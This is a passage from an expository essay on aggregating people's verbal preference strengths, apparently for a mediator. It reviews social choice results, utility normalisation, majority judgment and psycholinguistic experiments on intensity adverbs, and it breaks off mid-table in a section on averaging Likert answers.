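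D'Aspremont and Gevers also prove that if units are comparable but levels are not, the sum is the only rule that satisfies independence, treats everyone alike, and favours any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. A mediator that meets these three conditions therefore has to use the sum, which ignores how well off people already are.

### Why each person's own scale is not enough

Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when utilities are cardinal but cannot be compared between people. A mediator that asked better questions might learn exactly how each person's gaps compare with that person's other gaps, which is much more than a ranking, but the theorem would still apply.

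The proof relies on independence, which means that only the utilities of A and B may affect how the group ranks those two. If someone rates A at 10 and B at 8, multiplying this person's utilities by 5 and subtracting 40 is a permitted change. It leaves A at 10 but moves B to 0, so a gap of 2 becomes a gap of 10. Blackorby and Bossert give a general formula for choosing αᵢ and βᵢ to turn any two different utilities into any new pair in the same order. Only the order of the two numbers is always preserved, so the mediator is left with Arrow's rankings.

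The gap between a person's utilities for two options could be measured against a third option, but independence of irrelevant alternatives rules this out, so anyone who wants to use cardinal utilities has to compare people or give up independence. Sen reports that comparing people's utility levels is enough to escape Arrow's result, even without cardinal utilities. One comparison between people can therefore be more useful to a mediator than a precise scale for each of them.

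### Rough comparisons between people

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that economists had considered only full comparability of people's utilities or none. Sen's Nobel lecture gives an example of partial comparability. Few people would hesitate to say that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, although nobody can match their utilities one to one. Sen allows a range of possible units for utility and ranks two options only if every choice of units within the range gives the same ranking.

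Suppose again that the first person prefers A by 3 and the other two prefer B by 2, each in their own units. B has the larger total as long as the first person's unit is less than a third larger than the others'. If the range allows bigger differences, Sen's method leaves A and B unranked. If ten people moderately preferred B instead of two, the first person's unit could be more than six times as large as the others' and B would still have the larger total. A mediator could therefore report how much people's units would have to differ before its recommendation changed, which is easier to defend than asserting that the units are equal.

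Knowing only whose gap is larger doesn't help much, because in the running example it leaves open whether person 1's gain from A outweighs the other two people's combined losses. Roberts proves that if a method can use only the order of the gaps between the two options being compared, Arrow's conditions require it to add up the utilities of two particular people and ignore everyone else. The order of the gaps is enough for two people because, when they disagree, the option preferred by the person with the larger gap has the higher total.

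A mediator could instead avoid the largest single loss, which needs only the order of the gaps. That rule can go in a circle. Suppose three people have these utilities, in comparable units:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Moving from W to X gives one person 3 and takes 2 from each of the others, so the rule favours X. For the same reason, it favours Y over X and Z over Y. Yet all three people prefer W to Z. A mediator that always sided with the strongest feeling in a series of small disputes could leave everyone worse off.

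Roberts also describes a way to compare one person's gain with two people's combined losses. Suppose there is another option that person 2 prefers to B by exactly as much as person 3 prefers B to A. Person 2's gap between that option and A then equals the two losses combined, and the mediator can compare it directly with person 1's gain. This is the same method as the ruler for refunds, but it requires judging that two different people's preferences are exactly equal in strength.

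### Putting everyone on the same scale

Another common repair is normalisation, which means rescaling each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same spread. The simplest version gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Suppose two people rate three options as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's rating | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Person 2's rating | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Person 1, scaled | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
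| Person 2, scaled | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Scaled total | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0 |

B wins by 1.8 to 1.4. Removing C, which both people like least, changes person 1's scaled ratings to 1 for A and 0 for B, and person 2's to 0 for A and 1 for B, so the options tie at 1 each. Neither person has changed their mind about A or B, but person 1's small preference for A now spans the whole scale, as does person 2's larger preference for B.

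Adding a different option can make A win. Suppose the list includes an option D instead of C, and person 1 rates D at 8 while person 2 rates it at −50. Person 1's scaled ratings are then 1 for A and 0 for B and D, and person 2's are 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for D. A now wins by 1.9 to 1. Whoever draws up the list can influence the result by including an option that one participant loathes.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose a scale that gives everyone's utilities the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They object that the 0-to-1 scale depends only on the two extreme options. Someone who sorts nearly everything into "fine" and "terrible" then gets more influence than someone who has a few extreme likes and dislikes and finds most options similar. The paper is mainly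 about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give each theory "equal say", but it presents comparing people as the same formal problem.

The choice between the two scales can decide the outcome, as in this example with five options:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's rating | 20 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2's rating | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Total with equal ranges | **1.25** | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
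| Total with equal variances | 0.45 | **0.53** | −0.26 | 0.35 | −1.07 |

Person 1's ratings cluster near the ends of the scale, so their variance is larger than person 2's. Equalising the variances shrinks the gaps between person 1's ratings relative to person 2's, so B overtakes A.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for equalising variance. In the first, a person who is indifferent between all options has no say, and everyone else's say is the distance of their utilities from indifference. Equal say then means equal variance if distance is measured in the ordinary straight-line way, but other measures of distance give equal ranges or a third scale. The second argument is based on voting power. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the result, the right scale equalises the average difference in utility between pairs of options. If the size of the benefit from changing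 the result also counts, the right scale equalises variance. The case for variance therefore depends on which notion of equality seems most natural.

Normalising by variance doesn't solve the problem with removing C, either. With only two options, any scale of this kind gives both people the same gap, so A and B tie again, and larger groups get a majority vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that scaling separately for each choice leads to circular preferences. They prefer to normalise once, across all the choices that could ever arise. This would let some decisions matter more to one person than to another, but they concede that it would be much harder to use. A mediator with a few messages about a refund can't know how much the refund matters to the buyer compared with everything else they might want.

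*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by one of their collaborators, is more pessimistic about finding a principled scale and says that "in a certain sense, this work failed". It also notes that no reasonable normalisation satisfies independence or is immune to lying. Normalisation may still be a fair way to limit anyone's influence, but it cannot show that one person cares more overall than another, because it gives everyone's preferences the same spread.

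### Taking the median of shared grades

In *Majority judgment* (2010), the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose that voters grade each candidate in a common language and that the candidate with the highest median grade should win, which avoids adding grades altogether. The abstract of a talk with the same title suggests the grades Great, Good, Average, Poor and Terrible. If medians tie, the method removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the medians again, repeating as necessary.

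Majority judgment uses the median grade, so it picks the same winner whatever numbers are assigned to the grades, as long as the numbers keep the grades in order. It does require levels to be comparable across people, so that one voter's "Good" stands for the same level as another's. It also requires grades for the level of each option, which a mediator using the method would have to ask people to give.

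Critics object that the winner can lose a majority vote. Suppose three voters grade two candidates:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Great | Average | Poor | Average |
| Y | Good | Poor | Great | Good |

Voters 1 and 2 both prefer X, but Y wins because voter 3 sees a difference of three grades between X and Y, while the other two each see a difference of only one. The method's defenders consider it a merit that an intense minority can sometimes defeat an apathetic majority.

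Voters who have no preference between two candidates can also change which one wins. Suppose X's grades are Good, Good and Terrible, and Y's are Great, Average and Average. X wins with a median of Good. If two more voters grade both candidates Great, X's median is still Good but Y's rises to Great, and Y wins. Blackorby and Bossert list this dependence on unconcerned people as a general failing of rules based on a fixed position, such as the median. The exceptions are refinements such as one that settles ties among the worst-off by looking at the next worst-off. A sum doesn't have this problem, since the new voters would add the same amount to both totals.

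Balinski and Laraki reply to critics of voting on grades that their method, majority judgment, "resists strategic manipulation" and encourages honesty. It does resist some exaggeration, because a voter who already grades a candidate above its median gains nothing by grading it higher, whereas a higher score always raises a sum. But a voter who honestly grades a rival above its median may be able to lower that median by grading the rival Terrible. Majority judgment therefore suits words that people rank in the same order, as long as the group accepts that it will sometimes overrule a majority.

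### The cost of ignoring strength

The safest response to all these difficulties would be to ignore strength of preference. Computer scientists have tried to calculate how much total utility this can lose. They suppose that people have utilities but report only rankings. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the winner's.

Suppose a rule must choose one of ten options for 90 people, using only their rankings. Nine of the options are each ranked first by ten people, and everyone ranks the remaining option, J, second. Assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, as researchers usually do. If the rule picks one of the nine favourites, the ten people who ranked it first might be indifferent between all ten options, giving each 0.1, while the other 80 divide their utility equally between their own favourite and J. The winner's total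 is then 1, and J's is 41. If the rule picks J, the same rankings are also consistent with everyone caring only about their favourite, which would make J's total 0.

With *m* options, the best possible distortion grows in proportion to *m*² for rules that always pick a definite winner, and to √*m* for rules that may use a lottery. Distortion is smaller when there are few options. Suppose one person prefers A, two prefer B, and each person's utilities for the two options add up to 1. B's total is then at least 1 and A's is at most 2, so majority vote, which picks B, achieves at least half of the best possible total.

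Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Voting with Preference Intensities*, study ballots that let voters mark strong preferences. In their opening example, a vegetarian student ranks four restaurants and marks a sharp drop after the second. A professor who normally awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points wonders whether to award 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0 instead, or 3, 2.1, 0.9 and 0. Kahng and colleagues approach this problem of coding "strongly" by giving the mark an exact meaning. If a voter marks a strong preference for *a* over *b*, the voter's utility for *b* is at most α times their utility for *a*, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, *a* is worth at least twice as much to the voter as *b*.

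The price of ignoring intensities is the largest factor by which discarding the marks can increase distortion. If marking is voluntary and α is a fixed number below 1, this factor grows in proportion to √*m* for rules that use lotteries and at least in proportion to *m* for rules that pick a definite winner. It can be larger if voters must mark every strong preference, because an unmarked preference is then informative too.

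But the marks don't always improve the worst-case guarantee. If marking is voluntary, perhaps nobody will do it. Even if it is compulsory, the best guarantee for lotteries is proportional to √*m*, whatever the value of α. Still, in elections where voters reveal a lot through their marks, a rule that ignores the marks can do much worse than one that uses them.

These results are a strong argument for asking about intensity, but they don't justify converting adverbs to numbers and adding them up. "At least twice as much" requires a true zero, which an ordinary "strongly" doesn't supply. Assuming that everyone's utilities add up to 1 is also a normalisation that fixes in advance how utilities compare between people. How much is lost by using only rankings depends on such assumptions. Kahng and colleagues note that if people's preferences reflect distances in a shared space, as when each voter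 prefers the nearest candidate, a rule that uses only rankings can keep distortion to at most 3, however many options there are.

### Adding up the ranks of gaps

Gerasimou, whose work on ranking the gaps between options allows rankings that no utilities fit, also proposes a way to use such rankings for a group. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (Gerasimou, 2020) starts from the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. Gerasimou numbers each person's gaps from smallest to largest. An option's score is the number of the gap between it and that person's worst option, and the option with the highest total wins. If the gaps between adjacent options in each person's ranking are equal, the result is the same as the Borda count.

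In Gerasimou's example, four people rank four options and number their six gaps from 1 to 6:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 15 | 6 |
| Borda total | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The Borda count leaves *a*, *b* and *c* tied. The new score picks *b* because persons 3 and 4 both rank it third but still like it much more than their worst option.

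The method assumes that if a gap ranks higher on one person's list than another gap does on someone else's, the first person's preference is stronger. Gerasimou argues that the lists contain all the available information and that treating them unequally would be hard to justify. This is a reason to treat the lists equally, but it isn't evidence about how strong each person's preferences are. Someone who barely cares about any of the options also has a largest gap, which gets the same 6 as everyone else's.

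The sum also depends on the spacing of the ranks. Replacing 5 with 10 and 6 with 12, while keeping the lower numbers the same, would preserve the order of everyone's gaps, but *a* would win by 32 to 30. Gerasimou shows that the approach can also conflict with a sum of utilities when the utilities are comparable. In an example about dividing three items, person 1 values *a* over *b* by 15 and person 2 by 13. Gerasimou's criterion gives *a* to person 2, because the gap between *a* and *b* is person 1's smallest and person 2's middle one.

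Roberts offers a more modest reason for using ranks. If a mediator knows only people's rankings, it has no reason to expect one step to be larger than another, so equal steps are its best guess. The option with the highest Borda count is then an estimate of the option with the largest sum of utilities. One could defend coding words of preference strength as 1, 2, 3 in the same way, as a guess about what people usually mean by them. Evidence about how people use the words could then improve the guess or show that it is wrong.

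### Points as an agreed procedure

A group can also decide by points without claiming that the points measure or estimate anything. D'Aspremont and Gevers say they are concerned with judgments about social welfare, as opposed to committee decisions. Sen likewise calls voting "entirely natural" for elections, referendums and committees, though unsuitable for measuring how well off people are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that one possible purpose of giving everyone the same range is to reach an equitable agreement, even if there is no fact about how people's utilities compare. A numerical ballot can serve this purpose by giving everyone the same range of points.

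The test of permitted changes applies differently to such a procedure. When points stand for utilities, changing "strongly" from 3 to 5 should not matter unless the new number reflects a new fact. The same change creates a new rule when a group has agreed on the points. The group can still ask whether its rule is a good one, and may dislike, for example, a rule that lets an irrelevant option change the winner.

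People in an ordinary conversation with a mediator have made no such agreement. The mediator would have to show them how it coded their words, and let them confirm or change what they said, before it counts those words.

Like the conference chairs, the group also needs to settle the coding before anyone sees the results. It needs to settle the list of options and any rescaling by then too, because a mediator that could add an option like D to a normalised vote could choose the winner.

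Getting people to consent to the coding is harder than disclosing it to them. The person who strongly prefers A has a reason to favour 1, 2, 5, and the two who moderately prefer B have a reason to favour 1, 2, 3. If they choose the coding by majority vote, B's supporters win both that vote and the vote on the outcome. If they can't agree on a coding and fall back on a plain majority vote between A and B, that favours B's supporters too. The best time to agree on a coding is therefore before anyone knows which side they will be on, as when a club adopts standing rules or a team sets up a mediator for future disputes. In a single dispute that has already begun, everyone involved would have to accept the coding, including whoever it is likely to hurt.

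After the count, the mediator should tell the group whether a different coding would have changed the winner, so that nobody mistakes the total for a measure of how much the group cares.

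## Experiments on what intensity words mean to people

Researchers have studied what people mean by intensity words since at least the 1950s, mostly by asking them to turn the words into numbers. Their experiments cover words for agreement, quality, price, frequency and severity. None of the experiments described here measured how large a gap "strongly prefer A to B" expresses, so applying the results to preferences means assuming that adverbs work in much the same way in statements of preference.

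### Adverbs as multipliers

One early model comes from the psychologist Norman Cliff. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that certain adverbs multiply the value of the adjective they modify, and found support for this in data from an earlier study. Cliff returned to the idea in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959), and Nouwen, in *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification*, calls it Cliff's law. It can be written as

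*x* = *K* + *cs*,

where *x* is the rating of the whole phrase, *K* is the neutral point of the rating scale, *s* is the adjective's distance from neutral, and *c* is the adverb's multiplier. Suppose people rate "pleasant" at 8 and "unpleasant" at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 with a neutral point of 5. If "very" multiplies by 1.5, "very pleasant" comes to 5 + 1.5 × 3 = 9.5 and "very unpleasant" to 5 − 1.5 × 3 = 0.5.

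Cliff planned to define multiplying adverbs as those that obeyed the law, so a good fit among them can't show that adverbs of degree multiply in general.

More recent ratings give an idea of the multipliers. In *Ordering adverbs by their scaling effect on adjective intensity*, Ruppenhofer, Brandes and colleagues (2015) paired 14 adverbs with 16 adjectives, such as "good", "dumb" and "warm", and collected about 20 ratings of each phrase on a slider from −100 to +100. The table shows their scores from 0 to 100, which ignore whether the adjective was positive or negative, and the ratio of each score to that of the adjective alone.

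| Adverb | Score | Ratio to the adjective alone |
|---|---|---|
| extremely | 91.1 | 1.45 |
| very | 78.6 | 1.25 |
| (none) | 62.7 | 1.00 |
| quite | 59.9 | 0.96 |
| pretty | 52.5 | 0.84 |
| fairly | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| somewhat | 35.9 | 0.57 |
| slightly | 30.5 | 0.49 |

The order of the adverbs hardly changed from one adjective to another, with rank correlations above 0.9. Cliff's law also requires the ratios to stay the same, which is impossible near the end of a slider. If "extremely" always multiplied a rating by 1.45, any adjective rated above 69 would go past 100.

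An adverb might instead move an adjective's rating a fixed share of the way to the end of the scale. Ruppenhofer and colleagues use a measure of this kind to rank adverbs by the star ratings of Amazon reviews. In the table, "very" covers about 43% of the distance from 62.7 to 100. Both this rule and multiplication fit the averages in the table, but for an adjective rated 80, this rule predicts 88.5 with "very" and multiplication predicts 100.

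Even a perfect fit to Cliff's law would not determine the type of scale. Suppose "slightly", "moderately" and "strongly" multiply people's ratings by 1, 2 and 3, but their feelings grow with the square of the ratings. The feelings then also obey the law, because (*cs*)² = *c*²*s*², but with multipliers of 1, 4 and 9. Coding the words with one set of multipliers or the other gives different winners in the example with one strong preference for A and two moderate ones for B.

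A good fit would still be informative because, if feelings combine by multiplication, most ways of stretching the rating scale would spoil it. Only powers, such as squares and square roots, would preserve it. The fit would also locate a natural zero, since adding an adverb makes no difference at the neutral point.

### Agreement words on a line

Other researchers have measured intensity words to choose labels for questionnaires. *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (Sönning, 2025) averages the results of three such projects, including a 2007 report by Bernd Rohrmann. On a scale from 0 to 10, "very much" averages 8.7, "somewhat" and "partly" both average 3.5, "slightly" 2.4 and "hardly" 1.5. The step from "somewhat" to "very much" is almost five times as large as the step from "slightly" to "somewhat".

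Sönning uses these values to check a coding by the linguist Serge Sharoff, who gave 2 points for "strongly or very much so", 1 for "somewhat or partly", 0.5 for "slightly" and 0 for "none or hardly at all". The experimental values suggest 2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. If a mediator weighed one "very much" against two "somewhats", they would tie under Sharoff's coding, but the "very much" would win by 2 to 1.4 under the revised one.

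Hancock and Volante (2020), in *Quantifying the qualities of language*, measured how people interpret agreement words, including all three words in the running example. They recruited 102 students at an American university and excluded eight who failed attention checks or didn't finish. The students placed twelve phrases on a slider from −100 to +100. The table gives each phrase's mean position and standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread.

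| Adverb | With "agree" | With "disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| strongly | 90.0 (19.6) | −71.3 (56.8) |
| (none) | 64.4 (35.3) | −50.6 (49.2) |
| moderately | 47.0 (30.9) | −36.9 (38.2) |
| somewhat | 38.5 (21.4) | −18.5 (36.4) |
| mildly | 32.0 (27.3) | −22.9 (32.7) |
| slightly | 26.4 (26.5) | −14.0 (33.1) |

The weaker agreement phrases are closer together than the stronger ones. "Slightly" and "mildly" are 5.6 points apart, while "agree" and "strongly agree" are 25.6 points apart. Hancock and Volante compared the phrases' positions with evenly spaced positions and found a statistically significant difference only for the disagreement phrases. Every disagreement phrase was closer to zero than the matching agreement phrase.

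These means allow a rough check of Cliff's law. "Strongly" multiplies "agree" by 1.40 and "disagree" by 1.41, and "moderately" multiplies both by 0.73, as the law predicts. But "somewhat" multiplies "agree" by 0.60 and "disagree" by only 0.37, and the order of "somewhat" and "mildly" reverses between the two verbs. Each verb is also stronger without an adverb than with "moderately". If "prefer" behaves like "agree", a mediator should not treat a preference without an adverb as a weak one.

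Coded with these means, the two moderate preferences for B add up to 94 and the one strong preference for A counts for 90. B wins narrowly because "strongly" is 1.91 times as far from zero as "moderately". If B's supporters had said "somewhat" instead, A would have won 90 to 77.

Individual differences easily reverse this result. If people's readings vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, B's lead over A has a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of about 48 (the square root of 2 × 30.9² + 19.6²). A would come out ahead in about 47% of randomly chosen trios, so the coding is only slightly better than chance at telling which side's words stand for more. With only 94 people in the experiment, the average lead of four points is also smaller than its sampling error.

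"Strongly agree" is also a level grade, not a strength grade like "strongly prefer". Nobody can agree more than completely, but there is no obvious largest preference. A slider that ends at "complete agreement" might therefore push the ratings of strong words closer together, an effect with no parallel for preferences.

### Even and uneven steps

Frequency words are easier to check because they refer to something countable. Bocklisch, Bocklisch and Krems (2011), in *Sometimes, often, and always*, asked German students about 11 such words. For example, given a statement that their coursework "often" required a rapid pace, the students estimated how many tasks out of 100 this meant. They gave a typical number, a minimum and a maximum for each word.

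| Word (translated) | Mean typical number | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| infrequently | 18.5 | 6.4 |
| occasionally | 28.9 | 12.2 |
| sometimes | 33.1 | 11.0 |
| in half of the cases | 50.1 | 1.2 |
| frequently | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| often | 69.7 | 12.9 |
| always | 97.5 | 6.2 |

A common workplace questionnaire offers the answers "almost never", "infrequently", "sometimes", "often" and "always". By these estimates, "sometimes" and "often" are 37 tasks apart, while "almost never" and "infrequently" are only 10 apart.

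Bocklisch and colleagues represent each word by a fuzzy membership function, a curve that shows how well each number fits the word. The curve for "often" peaks near 70 and falls away on both sides, so 60 still fits the word fairly well, but 20 fits it poorly. Some curves overlap heavily, such as those for "occasionally" and "sometimes". These curves represent a word's meaning more accurately than a single number does, and they would let a mediator see when two people's words are too close to rank.

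Some sets of words do have even steps. Mutebi, Slack and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation of verbal descriptors for response options*, asked 350 patients to score five sets of questionnaire labels from 0 to 10. In the set "none, mild, moderate, severe, very severe", the patients put "mild" at 2.50 and "moderate" at 5.01, almost exactly where even spacing would put them. In another set, they put "a little bit" at 2.35 and "quite a bit" at 7.65, also close to even spacing. The other three sets fitted even spacing less well, so although people may tend to spread any five labels evenly over a scale, that can't fully explain the results. Whether a coding with equal steps is a good guess therefore depends on the words.

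### Differences between people

Hancock and Volante found that people differ in what they call "strength of response". Those who placed the agreement phrases far from zero also tended to place the disagreement phrases far from zero, with a correlation of −0.59 (negative because the phrases are on opposite sides of zero). This pattern would appear if each person had their own unit of measurement. If the person who strongly prefers A reads every word 5% more strongly than the average, A wins the example by 94.5 to 94. But the pattern might also appear because some people push any slider further than others do. Personality, age and gender did not explain the pattern.

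In *Context in category scales*, Cools, Hofmans and Theuns (2006) asked whether "fully agree" is equal to twice "agree". Participants judged seven phrases by giving numbers and by drawing lines, with the phrases either alone or on a scale of five, six or seven categories. The researchers reported little variation between people. The five-category scale was the least affected by context, and adding more extreme categories at the ends did not improve it.

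A later experiment by the same group suggests why its results look so different from Hancock and Volante's. Hofmans, Theuns and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Changes in Perceived Intensity of Verbal Qualifiers*, told 36 university students that "agree" was worth 90, or was a line of a certain length, and asked them to judge other Dutch phrases against it. A shared reference point removes some of the variation that comes from people using a slider differently. The researchers also excluded seven students whose numbers and lines were inconsistent.

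The two groups' results are close for the strongest phrase. The standard deviation for "fully agree" was about 20% of the mean among the 21 students in the larger group that Hofmans and colleagues analysed, compared with 22% for "strongly agree" on the American slider. The results differ much more for weaker phrases, with 28% for "rather agree" and 66% for "moderately agree". People may therefore agree fairly well about what "strongly" means and much less about what "moderately" means. The running example depends on both words.

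People from different backgrounds interpret some intensity words differently. Mutebi and colleagues found that readings of "somewhat" varied with age and education, and readings of "very severe" varied with income and the number of other illnesses a patient had. Sex was associated with readings of some words, but only in statistical models that were not significant overall. The researchers recommend adjusting for such differences when comparing groups of patients. A mediator that made similar adjustments would give one person's "somewhat" less weight than another's because of age or schooling, which many participants would consider unfair even if the averages were accurate.

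Evidence about culture is harder to interpret. *Adverb-Adjective Combination in Overseas Groups* (Cliff, 1960) extended the research on multipliers to English and French, and concluded only that the method "may have some utility" for exploring similarities and differences between languages. The experiments with German, Dutch and American students used different words and tasks, so differences between their results might have nothing to do with culture.

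### The cost of a strong word

Averages like these represent an adverb's force as part of its meaning. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, propose that much of this force comes from the effort of saying the word. On their account, "very" and "extremely" have the same literal meaning. "Very expensive" and "extremely expensive" each mean only that the price is above some threshold, which the listener has to work out.

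In their model, a speaker who wants to convey a price *d* gives each possible phrase *u* a utility of

*U*(*u*) = ln *P*(*d* | *u*, θ) − *C*(*u*).

The first term is higher when a listener who takes the phrase literally, with threshold θ, would consider the true price more likely. The second is a penalty for saying the phrase, which is larger for long or rare words. The speaker tends to choose phrases with high utility, and the listener infers the price and the threshold from that choice. A phrase with a smaller penalty would have been enough for an ordinary high price, so one with a larger penalty suggests a more extreme price. In a simulation with penalties of 1, 5 and 10, the listener inferred higher prices from the phrases with larger penalties, even though the phrases had the same literal meaning.

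Bennett and Goodman asked 30 people to estimate the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from descriptions such as "phenomenally expensive", using 40 different adverbs. Longer and rarer adverbs led to higher estimates, and each extra syllable added about 9%. But length and rarity explained only 1.5% of the variation in the estimates. In a second experiment, people ranked phrases with "old", "expensive", "beautiful" or "tall" by strength, and length and rarity explained 18% of the variation in the rankings.

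Bennett and Goodman acknowledge that these correlations don't establish cause. A word's extreme meaning may make it rare, since extreme things are rare and people seldom need words for them. This explanation works less well for word length.

Nouwen (2024), in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, objects that cost alone can't explain an intensifier's strength, because the meaning of the word it comes from also matters. Adverbs derived from negative words, such as "terribly" and "horribly", tend to express high degrees, while those derived from positive words, such as "pretty" and "fairly", tend to express moderate ones. Nouwen suggests that this is because extremes usually involve excess, which people dislike. For example, a horribly warm day is very hot, while a pleasantly warm one is moderately warm. Over time, the adverb stops expressing a good or bad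 evaluation but still expresses the same degree.

If Bennett and Goodman are even partly right, the same word can have a different force in different settings. Someone who types "I strongly prefer Tuesday" chose that over many other phrases, including the shorter "I prefer Tuesday", while someone who clicks a button labelled "strongly" chose from a short list on which every option takes the same effort. A value measured in one setting may therefore not hold in the other. The word should also lose some of its force if participants in a mediation start saying "strongly" about everything, because it becomes common.

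### Whether the line creates the scale

A slider returns a number even if the person has no amount in mind. The distance from 20 to 40 on the screen equals the distance from 60 to 80, but the two may not stand for equal differences in strength. Researchers would have to compare the answers with something else to find out.

Hofmans and colleagues made one such comparison, between the numbers people gave to phrases and the lengths of the lines they drew for them. Someone who gives one phrase twice the number of another should also draw a line twice as long for it. Most participants were consistent in this way, and the researchers concluded that both sets of answers were estimates of ratios. But someone who exaggerates strong words equally with numbers and lines would also pass this test. It shows that people's answers don't depend on which of the two methods they use, but it doesn't show that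 the answers are proportional to what they feel.

The same experiment shows that people can disagree about where zero intensity lies. When asked to rate the "intensity" of each phrase, 21 of the 29 students analysed gave the lowest value to "fully disagree", as if intensity meant the amount of agreement. The other eight gave low values to the middle phrases and high values to both "fully agree" and "fully disagree", as if it meant strength of opinion. When the phrases appeared without a scale, "fully agree" was 1.6 times as strong as "rather agree" for the larger group and 3.3 times as strong for the smaller one. If a mediator added up these values, two people who "rather agree" would outweigh one who "fully agrees" under the larger group's values but not under the smaller group's. Hofmans and colleagues had not predicted the two groups and call for replication.

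A similar confusion may have affected responses on the American slider. If every student had placed "strongly disagree" at or below zero, the standard deviation around the mean of −71.3 could have been at most about 45. It was 56.8, so some students must have placed the phrase on the positive side, perhaps because they were rating strength of opinion. Hancock and Volante suggest that people find negative numbers difficult. In either case, part of the apparent disagreement about the phrase comes from the rating task.

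The order of a scale's labels also matters. When Hofmans and colleagues reversed the printed scale so that "fully agree" came first, average readings did not change significantly, but in the larger group the standard deviation for "rather agree" rose from 34 to 140. In a separate survey of 156 people, reversing the scale left average answers about the same, though people chose "fully agree" somewhat more often when it came first.

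Hancock and Volante also had 326 students rate probability words from 0 to 100. "Impossible" averaged 10.6 and "always" 85.3. Few people can think an impossible event has a one-in-ten chance, so careless or cautious use of the slider must have pulled these averages towards the middle. The German students, who counted tasks out of 100, put "always" at 97.5. Some of the variation in the American results is therefore probably noise, and the 47% chance of a reversal in the running example may overstate how much people differ in what they mean.

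Most of these tasks also show each participant many words, which encourages them to place the words further apart. Nouwen cites three studies from the 1990s in which different people judged different words and intensifiers seemed to have no effect. A mediator is often in a similar position, since one person may say "strongly" and another "moderately" without either comparing the two words.

Hancock and Volante propose using such experiments to give each word a standard value and a figure for how much people differ about it. They suggest that this could turn rating scales into interval or even ratio scales. With standard values, everyone would code the words the same way, and the coding would be better informed than 1, 2, 3. But the values would not show that equal steps in the coding match equal steps in feeling, so the result would still be an agreed score or a prediction.

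All of these experiments measure what people take a word to mean, but a mediator needs to infer from a word how strongly the person feels. That inference depends on the person's reporting function, the relation between how strongly they feel and which word they choose. Two colleagues might both place "strongly" at 90 on a slider, even though one uses it about where to have lunch and the other only about issues they would resign over. To detect that difference, researchers would have to observe what each is willing to give up.

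## The dispute over averaging verbal survey answers

Survey researchers seldom observe what people are willing to give up. They usually assign a number to each verbal answer, average the numbers and compare groups, much as a mediator might code "strongly" as 3 and add up the scores. Psychologists and statisticians have argued about this practice for decades, and economists now do too, because some governments use happiness surveys to weigh the costs and benefits of policies.

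### One answer or a sum of answers

A Likert item (after the psychologist Rensis Likert) is a single question with ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale is a set of related items whose coded answers researchers add up or average, as Likert recommended. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reports that most researchers oppose treating the answers to a single item as interval data. Researchers disagree mainly about whether to treat the sums that way.

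Summing items helps because a total over ten items can take many more values than one answer, and a badly worded item has less influence on it. But anyone who adds up the items assumes that the steps within each item are equal. If people reserve "strongly agree" for extreme views on all ten items, scoring the answers in equal steps understates those views on every item, and therefore in the total. A mediator usually lacks the benefits of summing, because one remark from each participant resembles a single item.

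The objection to averaging goes back to Stevens, and Lord's parable about football numbers was an early reply. Susan Jamieson revived the objection in the journal *Medical Education* in 2004. She argued that researchers cannot assume that the steps between answers are equal, so they should avoid means and the parametric tests that rely on them, such as the t-test. Geoffrey Norman replied in 2010 that these tests are robust, meaning they give sound results even with small samples, skewed answers and unequal variances.

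### Error rates and attitudes

Norman's reply is about error rates. Suppose a researcher splits 1,000 people into two groups at random, treats both groups the same, and compares their coded answers with a t-test at the 5% level. The researcher will wrongly find a difference in about 5% of such experiments, whether they code "strongly" as 3 or as 5. The test only checks whether two sets of numbers differ by more than chance would explain, and for that purpose it doesn't matter where the numbers came from.

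Whether a difference in the numbers reflects a difference in attitude is a separate question. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) make this distinction in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which studies happiness surveys. False positives and false negatives come from sampling chance under one fixed coding. A larger sample won't prevent a result from changing when someone recodes the answers, because chance doesn't cause that change. Norman can therefore be right about the tests while Jamieson is right about what the averages mean.

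### When the coding decides which average is higher

Suppose both people in group X answer "moderately", while in group Y one person answers "slightly" and the other "strongly".

| Codes for slightly, moderately, strongly | Total for X | Total for Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
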